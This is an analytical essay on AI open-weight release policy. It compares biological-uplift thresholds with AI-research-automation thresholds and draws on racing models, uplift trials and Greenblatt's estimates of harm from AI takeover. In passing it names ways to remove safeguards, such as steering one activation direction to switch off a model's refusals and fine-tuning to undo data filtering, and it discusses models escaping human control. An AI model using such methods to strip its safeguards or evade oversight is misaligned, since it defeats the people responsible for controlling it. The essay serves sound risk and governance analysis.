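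A forum post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, points out that fully rational agents would make this kind of adjustment anyway. In its example, 15 people each decide whether to publish a risky paper, and each is 75% likely to judge it correctly. If they all follow their own judgement, a harmful paper comes out 99% of the time. If they allow for what the others' silence implies, each person who favours publication should go ahead only about 15% of the time. A harmful paper then comes out 43% of the time, and a good one stays unpublished 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time, so deciding together works much better than even perfect reasoning by individuals.

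In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975. AI developers could make a similar joint decision before a model is released, but thousands of anonymous downloaders could not make one afterward.

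A vote among developers would also be biased. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who think a technology is a bad idea may never develop the ability to use it, so a vote limited to those who can act leaves them out. A law could settle the matter within one country, but countries would still face the same problem among themselves.

Sharing the weights with a limited group is a compromise. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that authorities might still be able to stop the model from spreading further, although verifying that nobody had made another copy would be extremely hard. Once the weights are public, the main remedies left are warnings and individual restraint. Neither works on hostile actors, so a group that wants to decide jointly has to do so before the release.

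Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) argues that institutions limit the curse in most of life. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch them. Armstrong expected the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and gave future AI as an example of all three. A developer who publishes weights can't rely on later testing, because downloaders can use the model immediately.

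### Vetoes and lone dissenters

The curse also applies in reverse when any one member of a group can block something good. Suppose publishing a model would have a value of +1, and a rule requires all five developers in a group to agree. The chance that at least one wrongly refuses is 58%, the same as the chance of a wrongful release in the earlier example. With a majority vote, the chance of each mistake is only 3% if the developers' errors are independent. If only one company has a useful model, it can block publication by itself even without such a rule.

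*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, argues that people who defied the majority have usually done more good than harm. Its examples include Harriet Tubman and Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. The post argues that a general principle of conformity would add to existing social pressure and further hinder progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may support this view, but they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. These examples are a weak guide to publishing model weights, because few of these people could have caused a worldwide disaster by being wrong.

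A commenter on the post points out that if most people in a group take their opinion from the same source, their agreement is worth little more than one opinion. This would apply to a vote among developers who had all relied on the same safety assessment.

### The protective value of many developers

More independent developers also means more people working on defences. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models what happens when a developer withholds a model that both attackers and defenders could use. Well-resourced attackers may soon steal a similar model, distill one or build their own, while small defenders have to wait. In the paper's baseline, these attackers take an average of 1.05 years to get an adequate substitute, and defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have one, so an immediate release would mean that a further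 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders had access by then.

These acquisition times are assumptions. A release also helps opportunistic attackers who would otherwise have had nothing. Commey finds that each of the four policies in the model, from controlled access to a release with minimal restrictions, is best under some assumptions.

The argument transfers only partly to AI research. Commey's defenders are valuable partly because they protect different programs, in different languages and countries. Developers who all build on one released model may be less varied. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared two related Llama models and found that when both were wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. A thousand descendants of one model could share the same weaknesses, so several models with separate origins would probably offer better protection.

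### Competition and safety

Unlike the actors in the basic curse, companies also want to beat each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is s, the chance of disaster is 1 − s. The teams also have a level of enmity, e, which is 0 if they don't mind a rival succeeding and 1 if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

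If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, the chance of disaster with n teams is 1 − μ/(e × n), or zero if this is negative. When μ and e are both 1, the chance is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

More teams can also make the race safer. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', only the less capable teams cut safety, and one of these teams is less likely to win when there are more teams. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

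An open release could increase n by helping new teams to compete. It could also reduce μ, because teams that start from the same weights differ less in capability, so cutting safety gives them more of an advantage. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) similarly finds that firms are more likely to deploy AI too early when their technologies are alike, although some may wait for rivals to test the risks. These effects matter mainly for teams with a real chance of winning, since a university group that can't catch up has little competitive reason to cut safety.

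Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that labs go faster when they have more competitors. In this model, each lab gains from being early but counts only part of the risk that its speed creates for everyone. With two labs, they put 11% of their computing power into making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three labs, these figures rise to 50% and 75%, and with four or five, to 95% and 81%. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the direction of the change is more informative than the percentages. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* takes a different approach but similarly finds that when more firms share a fixed amount of resources, they spend more of it on speed and less on safety.

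In Gan's model, openness can also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, no lab could get ahead, and the labs would slow to the pace that suits them jointly. In the three-lab example, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 6%. Gan warns that this benefit shrinks if labs publish late or keep some research private, and that the model leaves out foreign rivals. An ordinary open-weight release omits much of what the developer learned, so it may bring in new competitors without removing the existing ones' reasons to race.

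Rivals can sometimes hold back without a formal agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that both lose everything in a disaster. They race when the risk is low, but if it is high enough, each has a reason to slow down even though it cares only about its own profits. This restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that breaks away can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Two large companies can learn something about each other's progress from released models and outside assessments. But when a research loop runs on private hardware, others may not know about a breakthrough until the loop's owner uses or publishes the result.

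## Whether biological uplift or AI research automation comes first

A release threshold matters only for models that would otherwise be released. If a developer already keeps its best models private because they are dangerous in biology, a threshold for AI research automation doesn't change its decisions. The threshold that limits releases is therefore the one models reach first.

"First" can mean first in the leading companies' closed models, in models that anyone can download, or in what developers have declared. The order is clearest in the declarations, but they are the weakest guide to what the models can do.

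### The declarations

In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. (Companies often assess these together, so a "biological" rating may cover more than biology.) On 17 July, in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treated a model as High in biology and chemistry for the first time, meaning that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI did the same in August for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

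Google came close to a declaration on 1 August. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the model had enough knowledge to set off an early warning, but the company needed more study to decide whether the model had reached the critical level. Nearly a year later, a Google DeepMind vice president said that no model had reached that level, as reported in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026).

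| Date | Company and model | Field | Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Biological and similar weapons | Stronger safeguards, need for them undetermined |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | High, as a precaution |
| August 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Biological and similar weapons | Early warning, critical level undecided |
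| August 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | AI research | Critical levels not reached |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Weapons help for state programmes | Not confidently ruled out |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | AI research (AI R&D-4) | Not reached, but harder to rule out |
| July 2026 | Google | Biology | Critical level not reached |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | AI research | Threshold met, based on expected models |

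Biology came before AI research automation in the companies' declarations. Anthropic's biological safeguards came about 18 months before its declaration on AI research automation. OpenAI has treated models as High in biology since July 2025. Its September 2026 announcement that it had an automated research intern concerned a company goal, not a rating under its framework.

### How precaution moves the dates

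Anthropic and OpenAI both took precautions before they had shown that their models were dangerous. Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger protections if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections, and wanted to practise using them before they became necessary. OpenAI said it did not have "definitive evidence" that its model could help a novice in the way its threshold describes.

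Under a standard like this, when a company makes a declaration depends on its uncertainty as well as on what the model can do. Suppose a company declares as soon as it sees a 10% chance that a model has crossed the line, and its uncertainty about the crossing date follows a normal distribution. It then declares 1.28 standard deviations before its best estimate of that date. If the standard deviation is 12 months for biology and four months for research, it declares biology about 15 months early and research about five months early. It would therefore declare biology first even if its best estimate put the research crossing nine months before the biology crossing.

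The numbers are invented, but uncertainty is probably greater in biology. A company can watch its own staff use a model for research every day, whereas a laboratory trial takes months and nobody can ethically test the real harm. Anthropic's declaration about AI research was also early because it relied on a forecast, so precaution made both dates earlier.

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was below the AI R&D-4 threshold, but wrote that this judgement was becoming more difficult and more subjective than it would like. In the same month, according to James Zhang, Anthropic also could not confidently rule out that the model might help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. That is a higher threshold than the one behind the 2025 safeguards, which concerned less capable actors.

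The two kinds of threshold also require different levels of capability. OpenAI's High level in biology is about help for a novice, while its High level in self-improvement is about help for its own researchers, who are much harder to help. Google's Deep Think averaged 0.96 on RE-Bench, close to the experts' reference solutions, but Google DeepMind still recorded both of its research levels as not reached. In biology, detailed technical knowledge was enough for an early warning and extra safeguards. An earlier declaration in biology therefore partly reflects where companies set their thresholds. Anthropic has also revised its thresholds, for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 and for research in July.

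### Biology on a computer and in the laboratory

Closed models were early to outperform people on tests of expert knowledge. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that leading models also match or exceed experts on longer digital tasks that combine biology with programming.

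*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices can use that knowledge. In the study, 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests with an expert comparison.

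These results have two weaknesses. Only ten participants answered the written and multiple-choice questions, which make up six of the eight sets. The experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, so time may explain part of the novices' lead. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices missed some correct answers that the models could give on their own. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

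The laboratory results are much weaker. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The novices worked in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

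AI did seem to help with parts of the work. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant, and more of its members got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For comparison, the forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

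The trial is strong evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but it can't exclude a moderate one. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of people to finish without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few finished in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Smaller studies show a similar gap between work on paper and work in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials found notable uplift when novices worked on acquiring biological weapons, and that this finding contributed to the stricter safeguards for Opus 4. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a separate 2025 Anthropic laboratory study with eight participants that found no evidence of uplift. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two larger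 studies from 2026 and concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

The gap has several plausible explanations. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. Some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants who used AI more did not do better on the one task where the researchers could check this. During the trial, participants with access to AI came to see it as less useful, while those without access came to see it as more useful.

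None of this shows how much AI helps a trained biologist, who already has the manual skills and can recognise a bad answer. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained biologists may gain more than novices, as scientists did in recent studies of AI research assistants. A small group with one competent biologist could therefore be closer to a dangerous level of capability than a group of novices using the same model.

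### The order in closed models

In 2025 the evidence on AI research automation was much like the evidence on biological uplift. Models did well on research tests, but METR's trial found that experienced programmers took longer with AI than without it. The biology trial also did not find the practical gain that test scores had suggested.

The evidence has since diverged, because METR's 2026 pilot and its assessment of Anthropic both found large practical gains in AI research. Hong and colleagues' trial ended in August 2025, before the models behind these results existed. Biological ability has presumably improved since then too, but the trial can't show by how much.

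Closed models reached expert-level knowledge of biology before they could do anything resembling automated AI research. But the evidence of a large practical effect on the work is stronger for AI research than for biology. This could mean that practical ability in AI research came first, or only that companies measure their own research far more often than anyone runs an eight-week laboratory trial.

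### Biological tests of open-weight models

By August 2025, open-weight models had reached the level of the leading closed models on some biology tests. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI found that it scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. Zhang notes that DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, whose weights were already public, performed comparably. OpenAI rated gpt-oss-120b below High and published it less than three weeks after rating ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence.

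The broadest comparison is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the American company Reflection AI published in November with its first open-weight model, Beam. The report compares 13 open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, on questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, reports that a score of 31% is above the median for expert biologists answering questions in their own areas. All 13 models scored higher than that, from 48.3% to 61%, and Beam scored highest.

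The narrow range suggests that this kind of knowledge was already widespread in the first open-weight models that Reflection AI tested. Scores varied more on tasks that require tools. Three models succeeded in every attempt at one such task, but no model averaged more than 46.2% on another.

Reflection AI also ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific education. Each had five hours to use either Beam or Kimi K3 to plan how to make a dangerous virus, without access to a laboratory. Eight of the ten people using Kimi K3 scored zero, as did nine of the ten using Beam. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

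That conclusion goes further than the data allow. The trial had no group without AI, so it can compare Beam with Kimi K3 but can't measure how much either one adds. Ten people per group is also very few when the concern is a rare success. If one user in ten could produce a good plan with a model, there is a 35% chance that nobody in a group of ten would do so. A model with thousands of downloads will have many more chances to help someone produce one.

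In an independent evaluation, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The model refused none of the sensitive biology tasks. The Next Web also reports that Z.AI had published no safety framework for the model, although the company later contributed to the framework by Tse and colleagues.

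Opus 4.7 is a 2026 model, so a model a few months behind it is very probably ahead of Opus 4, which received extra safeguards in May 2025. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how models respond to risky biology requests, cites an Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models are four months behind closed ones. Other estimates go up to a year. With a lag of four months to a year, open-weight models that match the closed models of May to August 2025 would have appeared between September 2025 and August 2026. People can now download models at about the level that led three companies to add biological safeguards to their own.

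If the same lag applies to Anthropic's research declaration of November 2026, open-weight models would reach that level between March and November 2027. It could be later, because Anthropic relied partly on a forecast and has methods and chips that outsiders lack. Open-weight models have improved quickly on research tests, but no evaluator has shown that one comes close to doubling progress. By this measure, open-weight models reached the biological level first, although that level was precautionary.

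Developers of open-weight models might not declare that a model has reached a research threshold, even if it has. Reflection AI rates its models on biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but has no category for AI research. The red lines that Tse and colleagues refer to cover the same four areas plus large-scale manipulation, so research ability would count only as part of loss of control, if at all.

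### Materials, chips and feedback

An attacker needs more than the knowledge of how to make a pathogen. Google DeepMind points out that a real attempt also requires specialised skills and restricted tools and materials, and is prone to failure. Hong and colleagues gave their participants the laboratory and the materials, and about 94% still didn't finish the core tasks. These obstacles delay the harm, but they don't limit it to large organisations. A small group can attempt a biological attack without a data centre, whereas building a generally stronger AI model takes a very large number of chips.

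Models can improve faster at AI research than at biology. An agent can train a small model like NanoGPT in minutes, see whether a change helped and try again. Because results can be scored this quickly, developers can also train models on research tasks. Biology experiments take days or weeks, need physical supplies and can fail for reasons that nobody records, so a model gets much less practice at them.

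Laboratory automation could reduce this difference. In *ABC-Bench*, an OpenAI model wrote and ran a working protocol for a standard DNA procedure on a laboratory robot. For people who have such a robot, this removes the need for some of the manual skill in one step. If many laboratories worked this way, the large trial's finding about novices doing laboratory work would become less relevant.

Because of these differences, AI research ability will probably grow faster than practical biological ability. Biological ability could still reach a release threshold first, because it started ahead and companies have set its threshold low.

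### Filtering the training data

A developer can try to limit a model's biological ability by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues argue that this step matters more for open-weight models, because their developers lose most other controls once the weights are released. Dangerous biology is a fairly small part of what a general model learns, so a developer could remove much of it and still have a product that writes good code.

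The same approach would hardly work for AI research, which depends on programming, mathematics and carrying out long tasks with tools, all abilities that customers pay for. Reflection AI built Beam for coding, reasoning and work as an agent, and used 10,500 chips to train it on more than 100 million attempts at tasks over four weeks. Removing machine learning papers from the data might make such a model less knowledgeable about the field, but it could still read the papers online.

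A model trained on filtered data can still read biology papers online, and anyone who downloads it can fine-tune it on them. Filtering therefore works best against people who lack the skill to restore the missing knowledge. Its effect will also depend on how much the model can infer from the ordinary biology that developers want to keep in the training data for medical uses. Reflection AI has not yet tried this kind of filtering. It removed personal data and sexual content from Beam's training data, but put off filters that target specific harms until future models.

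If filtering does work, AI research automation comes first for some releases. A model could then be weak in biology but strong in research, so a biological threshold would allow its release and a research threshold would not. The model could also help users undo the filtering, since that 
involves choosing data and fine-tuning a model on it, which PostTrainBench measures.

### Which threshold stops a release

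A developer that applies OpenAI's precautionary standard already can't release the weights of its strongest models, because they are treated as High in biology and most of the misuse protections that rating requires stop working once the weights are public. A threshold for AI research automation would affect such a developer's releases only if the developer filtered its training data well enough to bring a capable model below High in biology.

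Biological risk constrains developers much less if they measure marginal risk against other open-weight models. Reflection AI rated Beam "Limited" in biology, its term for a model that does not materially add to the threat from comparable open-weight models. Beam scored highest of the 13 models on the pathogen test, but four others scored within a percentage point of it. Each release makes the next one easier to justify, so a biological threshold of this kind may never block a release.

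For these developers, research ability could be the first threshold that matters, because no open-weight model is yet known to speed up research as much as the best closed ones. Once somebody publishes one that does, the same comparison would allow the release of the next research-capable model as easily as it allowed Beam's.

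## Whether the research threshold outweighs misuse thresholds

The claim that AI research ability should set the limit on open release can mean three things. The first is that models will reach the research threshold before any misuse threshold. The second is that releasing a model above the research threshold would do the most expected harm. The third is that people who download such a model would soon build others that cross every misuse threshold.

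Each of these can be true without the others. Suppose a developer has thresholds for cyberattacks, biology and AI research, and that releasing a model at the biological threshold would cause 100,000 deaths in expectation, because it would make the danger public a year early. The table shows three invented cases.

| What is true | When models reach the research threshold | Time for downloaders to cross every misuse threshold | Expected deaths from a release at the research threshold |
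|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest only | A year before any misuse threshold | 6 years | 1,000 |
| Greatest harm only | A year after the cyber threshold | 6 years | 1,000,000 |
| Gateway only | A year after the cyber threshold | 6 months | 8,000 |

In the "earliest" case, few downloaders have the chips to do much with the model, and everyone else has years to prepare. Progress is just as slow in the "greatest harm" case, but there is a 1% chance that a downloader eventually loses control of a system, which then kills 100 million people. In the "gateway" case, dangerous successors appear quickly, but another developer would have published an equally good research model a month later. The release therefore brings the danger forward by only a month, causing about 8,300 deaths.

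If the gateway claim is true, testing a model for biological and cyber abilities before release is not enough. Expected harm determines how much benefit a developer should give up to avoid crossing a threshold.

### The upstream argument

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six abilities that should trigger burdensome precautions, including the ability to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Karnofsky, who discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, warns that models developed through such research might be vastly better than people at weapons development, hacking and persuasion, and in fields for which nobody has set a threshold, such as robotics. Automated AI research can produce all these abilities, so a test of what a model can do in biology today understates what its release makes possible.

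Karnofsky applies this to theft. A state-backed programme that was far behind could steal a leading model and quickly become competitive, or even pull ahead if it invested more or took less care. The earlier warning from *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that automated development worsens the spread of dangerous abilities rests on the same reasoning, which applies even if the model someone obtains isn't dangerous yet.

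Google calls research ability a "substantial cross-cutting risk factor" because it can lead to severe harm through misuse, misaligned models or wider changes in society. When Google judges whether safeguards make a deployment acceptable at a misuse threshold, it considers what other public models can already do. Its list of considerations for the research thresholds leaves this out, although it allows such comparisons when setting security levels for both kinds of threshold. Google doesn't explain the difference, but the difference fits the upstream argument, because comparing two models' present abilities is little help in predicting what people will build with them.

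Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* ranks the ability to accelerate AI progress "among the most dangerous capabilities an AI can possess". It recommends that a company pause development once the pace of progress has doubled, unless it already has strong protections, including security that can stop a state from stealing the weights.

Developers' tests before an open release mostly follow the misuse thresholds. The American company Thinking Machines released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the company's own tests, checks by four outside organisations, and versions of the models that the company fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The tests covered weapons, cyberattacks, harm to vulnerable users and loss of control, but none of the tests described measured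 how well the models do AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, he listed cyber, biological and alignment risks to test for, but not research ability.

### From a research-capable model to a dangerous one

The upstream argument works only if someone builds a stronger model, that model is dangerous, and it arrives sooner than a similar one would have anyway. If the stronger model has to be better in general, most downloaders have too few chips to build it.

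A better model isn't necessarily more dangerous in every field. Thinking Machines suspects that some dangerous abilities don't appear unless developers train for them. In biology, much of the relevant knowledge is specific experimental findings, such as protocols and reagents, which a model learns from particular documents. The company cites studies in which removing such documents from the training data lowered scores on tests of harmful abilities but left unrelated abilities intact.

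If Thinking Machines is right, people who improve a filtered model for ordinary purposes won't make it dangerous in biology by accident. But someone who wants a dangerous model can try to use the released model to undo the filtering. Harmful cyber ability is probably harder to separate from useful ability, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one. The gateway claim is therefore more plausible for cyberattacks than for biology, where an attacker also needs a laboratory.

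The timing is easier to see with a formula. Let a be the time a downloader needs to build a dangerous model with the released one, b the time it would need without it, and c the time until somebody else publishes an equally dangerous model. The release brings the danger forward by:

min(b, c) − min(a, c)

Suppose the leading company will reach the dangerous ability in 12 months and an open-weight model will match it six months later, so c is 18 months. A downloader that needs three years with the released model and five without it makes no difference, because the open-weight model with the dangerous ability arrives first. If the downloader instead needs one year with the released model and three without it, the release brings the danger forward by six months. At 100,000 deaths a year, the expected number of additional deaths would be 50,000 multiplied by the chance that the downloader succeeds.

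The value of c is uncertain. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts open models 6 to 18 months behind the best closed ones, longer than most of the estimates given earlier, and predicts that the gap will grow. c also depends on whether other developers respect misuse thresholds. If all of them refused to publish biologically dangerous models, c might be ten years. The downloader that needed three years instead of five would then bring the danger forward by two years, although it made no difference with the earlier value of c.

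The upstream argument is strongest when misuse thresholds work, because releasing a model that can automate AI research then gives people a way around them. The argument is weaker for the biological abilities that open-weight models already have, since people can download those models directly. It matters more for abilities that no public model has yet, such as helping experts design new pathogens.

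Fine-tuning a model for a single dangerous skill takes much less time than building a generally stronger model. Developers can detect some of this risk by training the model further before release, as Wallace and colleagues did in biology and cybersecurity. The test would be more realistic if the candidate model also helped to design the training. Even then, it couldn't show what a well-equipped company might build over several years.

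### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also thinks that future systems matter more than the released model itself, but this leads him to tolerate some releases that a biological threshold would prevent. In *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates that releasing open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world where nobody releases such models and closed ones have good safeguards.

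Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. Covid killed about 30 million people, and Greenblatt thinks the models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points, or some pandemics deadlier than Covid.

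The estimate also depends heavily on how many people would try. One commenter pointed out that terrorists already have many cheap ways to cause enormous damage and rarely use them. Greenblatt agreed that there are few potential attackers, but replied that the estimated probabilities are low enough for a handful of slightly competent attempts to account for them. He also worries that one well-publicised attack could inspire others.

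Greenblatt values the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and doubts that open weights bring other benefits that large. His case for tolerating the releases depends on a much bigger risk, AI takeover, which he considers roughly 30% likely. He puts expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, about 1.6 billion people. If a year of open release reduced those expected deaths by one part in 16,000, it would prevent as many deaths as it caused.

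He thinks open weights could do this by helping researchers outside AI companies, who can fine-tune the models freely, remove their refusals and study their internals. The releases would also make more people aware of what AI can do, which might lead to better preparation and make it harder for a small group to seize power with AI.

The calculation applies equally in the other direction. If open weights increased the larger risk by one part in 16,000, for instance by helping outsiders build more capable systems, the total harm would double. Nobody can measure effects this small, so the conclusion depends on judging whether the overall effect is good or bad. Greenblatt thinks it is probably good at this level of capability, but he is unsure.

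He doesn't campaign for these releases, which he describes as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He also thinks people mainly worried about AI takeover shouldn't campaign against them. In his view, a company that published such a model without the approval of an impartial, legitimate body would be acting unilaterally and aggressively.

### Where the upstream argument changes direction

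Under the upstream argument, the harm future models could do is a reason not to release today's. For moderately capable models, Greenblatt thinks concern about future models mostly favors release. A model that can help an amateur with biology but is poor at AI research does little to speed up the development of more powerful systems, yet safety researchers can use it to prepare for them. On this view, withholding the model may save lives now but lead to more deaths later.

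Greenblatt expects this to change once models can speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.5, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. He doesn't explain why he chose 1.5, but the general reason is that above some level, a release does more to hasten dangerous systems than to help people prepare for them. He would reconsider if researchers had largely solved AI misalignment.

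Figures from earlier sections suggest where this limit might be. In Greenblatt's model of research output, researchers with fixed compute need about 2.1 times the labour to make progress 1.5 times as fast. The estimates based on Anthropic's code output gave an uplift of 1.6 for current open-weight models and 2.4 for an open-weight equivalent of Claude Mythos Preview. Current models would therefore be below the limit of 2.1, and the equivalent of Mythos Preview would be above it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so if open-weight models lag by up to a year, an equivalent would appear by about April 2027. But the uplift estimates are rough enough that either model could be on the other side of the limit.

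Greenblatt therefore expects more harm from crossing the research threshold than the amateur biological threshold, even if models reach the research threshold later. He thinks open release would also become more clearly harmful once models can significantly speed up expert research on biological weapons, so this comparison doesn't extend to every biological threshold. He is less certain about expert biological research than about AI research.

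### Whether safety research needs the largest models

Greenblatt's argument depends on the released models being useful for safety research, and commenters disagreed about how useful the largest ones are. One commenter found little sign that safety researchers had used the weights of DeepSeek's large R1 and V3 models. The researchers mostly used models with 8 billion or 32 billion parameters. Small models become dangerous later than large ones, and developers can filter biology out of their training data at less commercial cost. A developer could therefore publish its small models, keep its largest private and still provide most of the benefit to safety research.

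Greenblatt replied that researchers also use models with 70 billion parameters, some of which come close to the frontier, and that larger models will become more useful as the tools for studying them improve. He also thought there was a substantial chance that further open releases would hardly matter either way.

Open weights have helped safety research. Thinking Machines lists several findings that depended on them, including that changing a single direction in a model's internal activity can switch off its refusals, and that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. The forum post *Some thoughts on open-source AI* also calls open models key to progress in understanding how AI systems work internally.

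These findings show that researchers need access to weights, but not that everyone does. A company can let vetted researchers study a model's internals on its own servers. Thinking Machines sells a service, Tinker, that lets customers fine-tune a model without downloading it, so the company can monitor them and withdraw access. Greenblatt accepts that better access for safety researchers would greatly reduce the benefits of open weights. But the developer chooses the researchers, and may not choose those most likely to embarrass it.

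### A general ability and a named danger

A misuse threshold is based on a specific victim and a specific way of causing harm. In biology, a developer can describe the attacker, the pathogen and the steps the model would help with, and then test those steps. Research ability isn't tied to a particular victim, since the same skill can improve a hospital's model or a fraudster's. Most people who use it will do nothing wrong, so a threshold based on it blocks a lot of useful work to prevent a harm that nobody can describe in detail.

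Karnofsky's criteria strengthen this objection. He looks for threats with at least a nontrivial chance of doing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion. He also says that precautions should prevent more damage than they cost, counting delays to useful applications. He admits that the most extreme risks from AI research are "speculative and highly debatable". The biological danger is much easier to estimate, even if Greenblatt's figure could be badly wrong.

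The best reply to the objection that research automation has no named victim is that this is part of the danger. A list of misuse pathways covers only dangers people have already thought of, while a model good at research can help produce abilities that aren't on the list. Karnofsky and Anthropic also value research ability as an early warning of similar abilities in other fields, such as robotics and surveillance, even if AI never speeds up its own progress.

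When the danger is specific, it is also possible to build a defence against it. Better screening of orders for synthetic DNA would reduce the risk from amateur biologists, whoever has the model. The nearest equivalent for AI research is control over large supplies of chips, which would not prevent small specialised improvements. The objection is therefore a good reason to ask for strong evidence before setting the threshold at a low level of research ability, but not to have no threshold at all.

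### Concentration of power

Withholding research-capable models leaves them with the few companies that made them. On 24 July 2026, a large group of companies argued in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, weakens competition and leaves critical technology in few hands. Many of the signatories, which include Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, sell chips, hosting or products that benefit from free models.

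The concern is about power as well as commerce. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects to a handful of private companies deciding who may work at the frontier.

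Withholding a model gives a company a larger advantage when the model can do AI research, because the company can use it to build the next model. It gains little from being the only one with a model skilled in virology. Karnofsky warns that a company with a lead of a few months could use AI research automation to develop vastly more capable models than its rivals, upsetting the balance of power between companies or countries. A threshold for open release does not prevent this, because it restricts outsiders' access to the model but not the company's own use of it for research.

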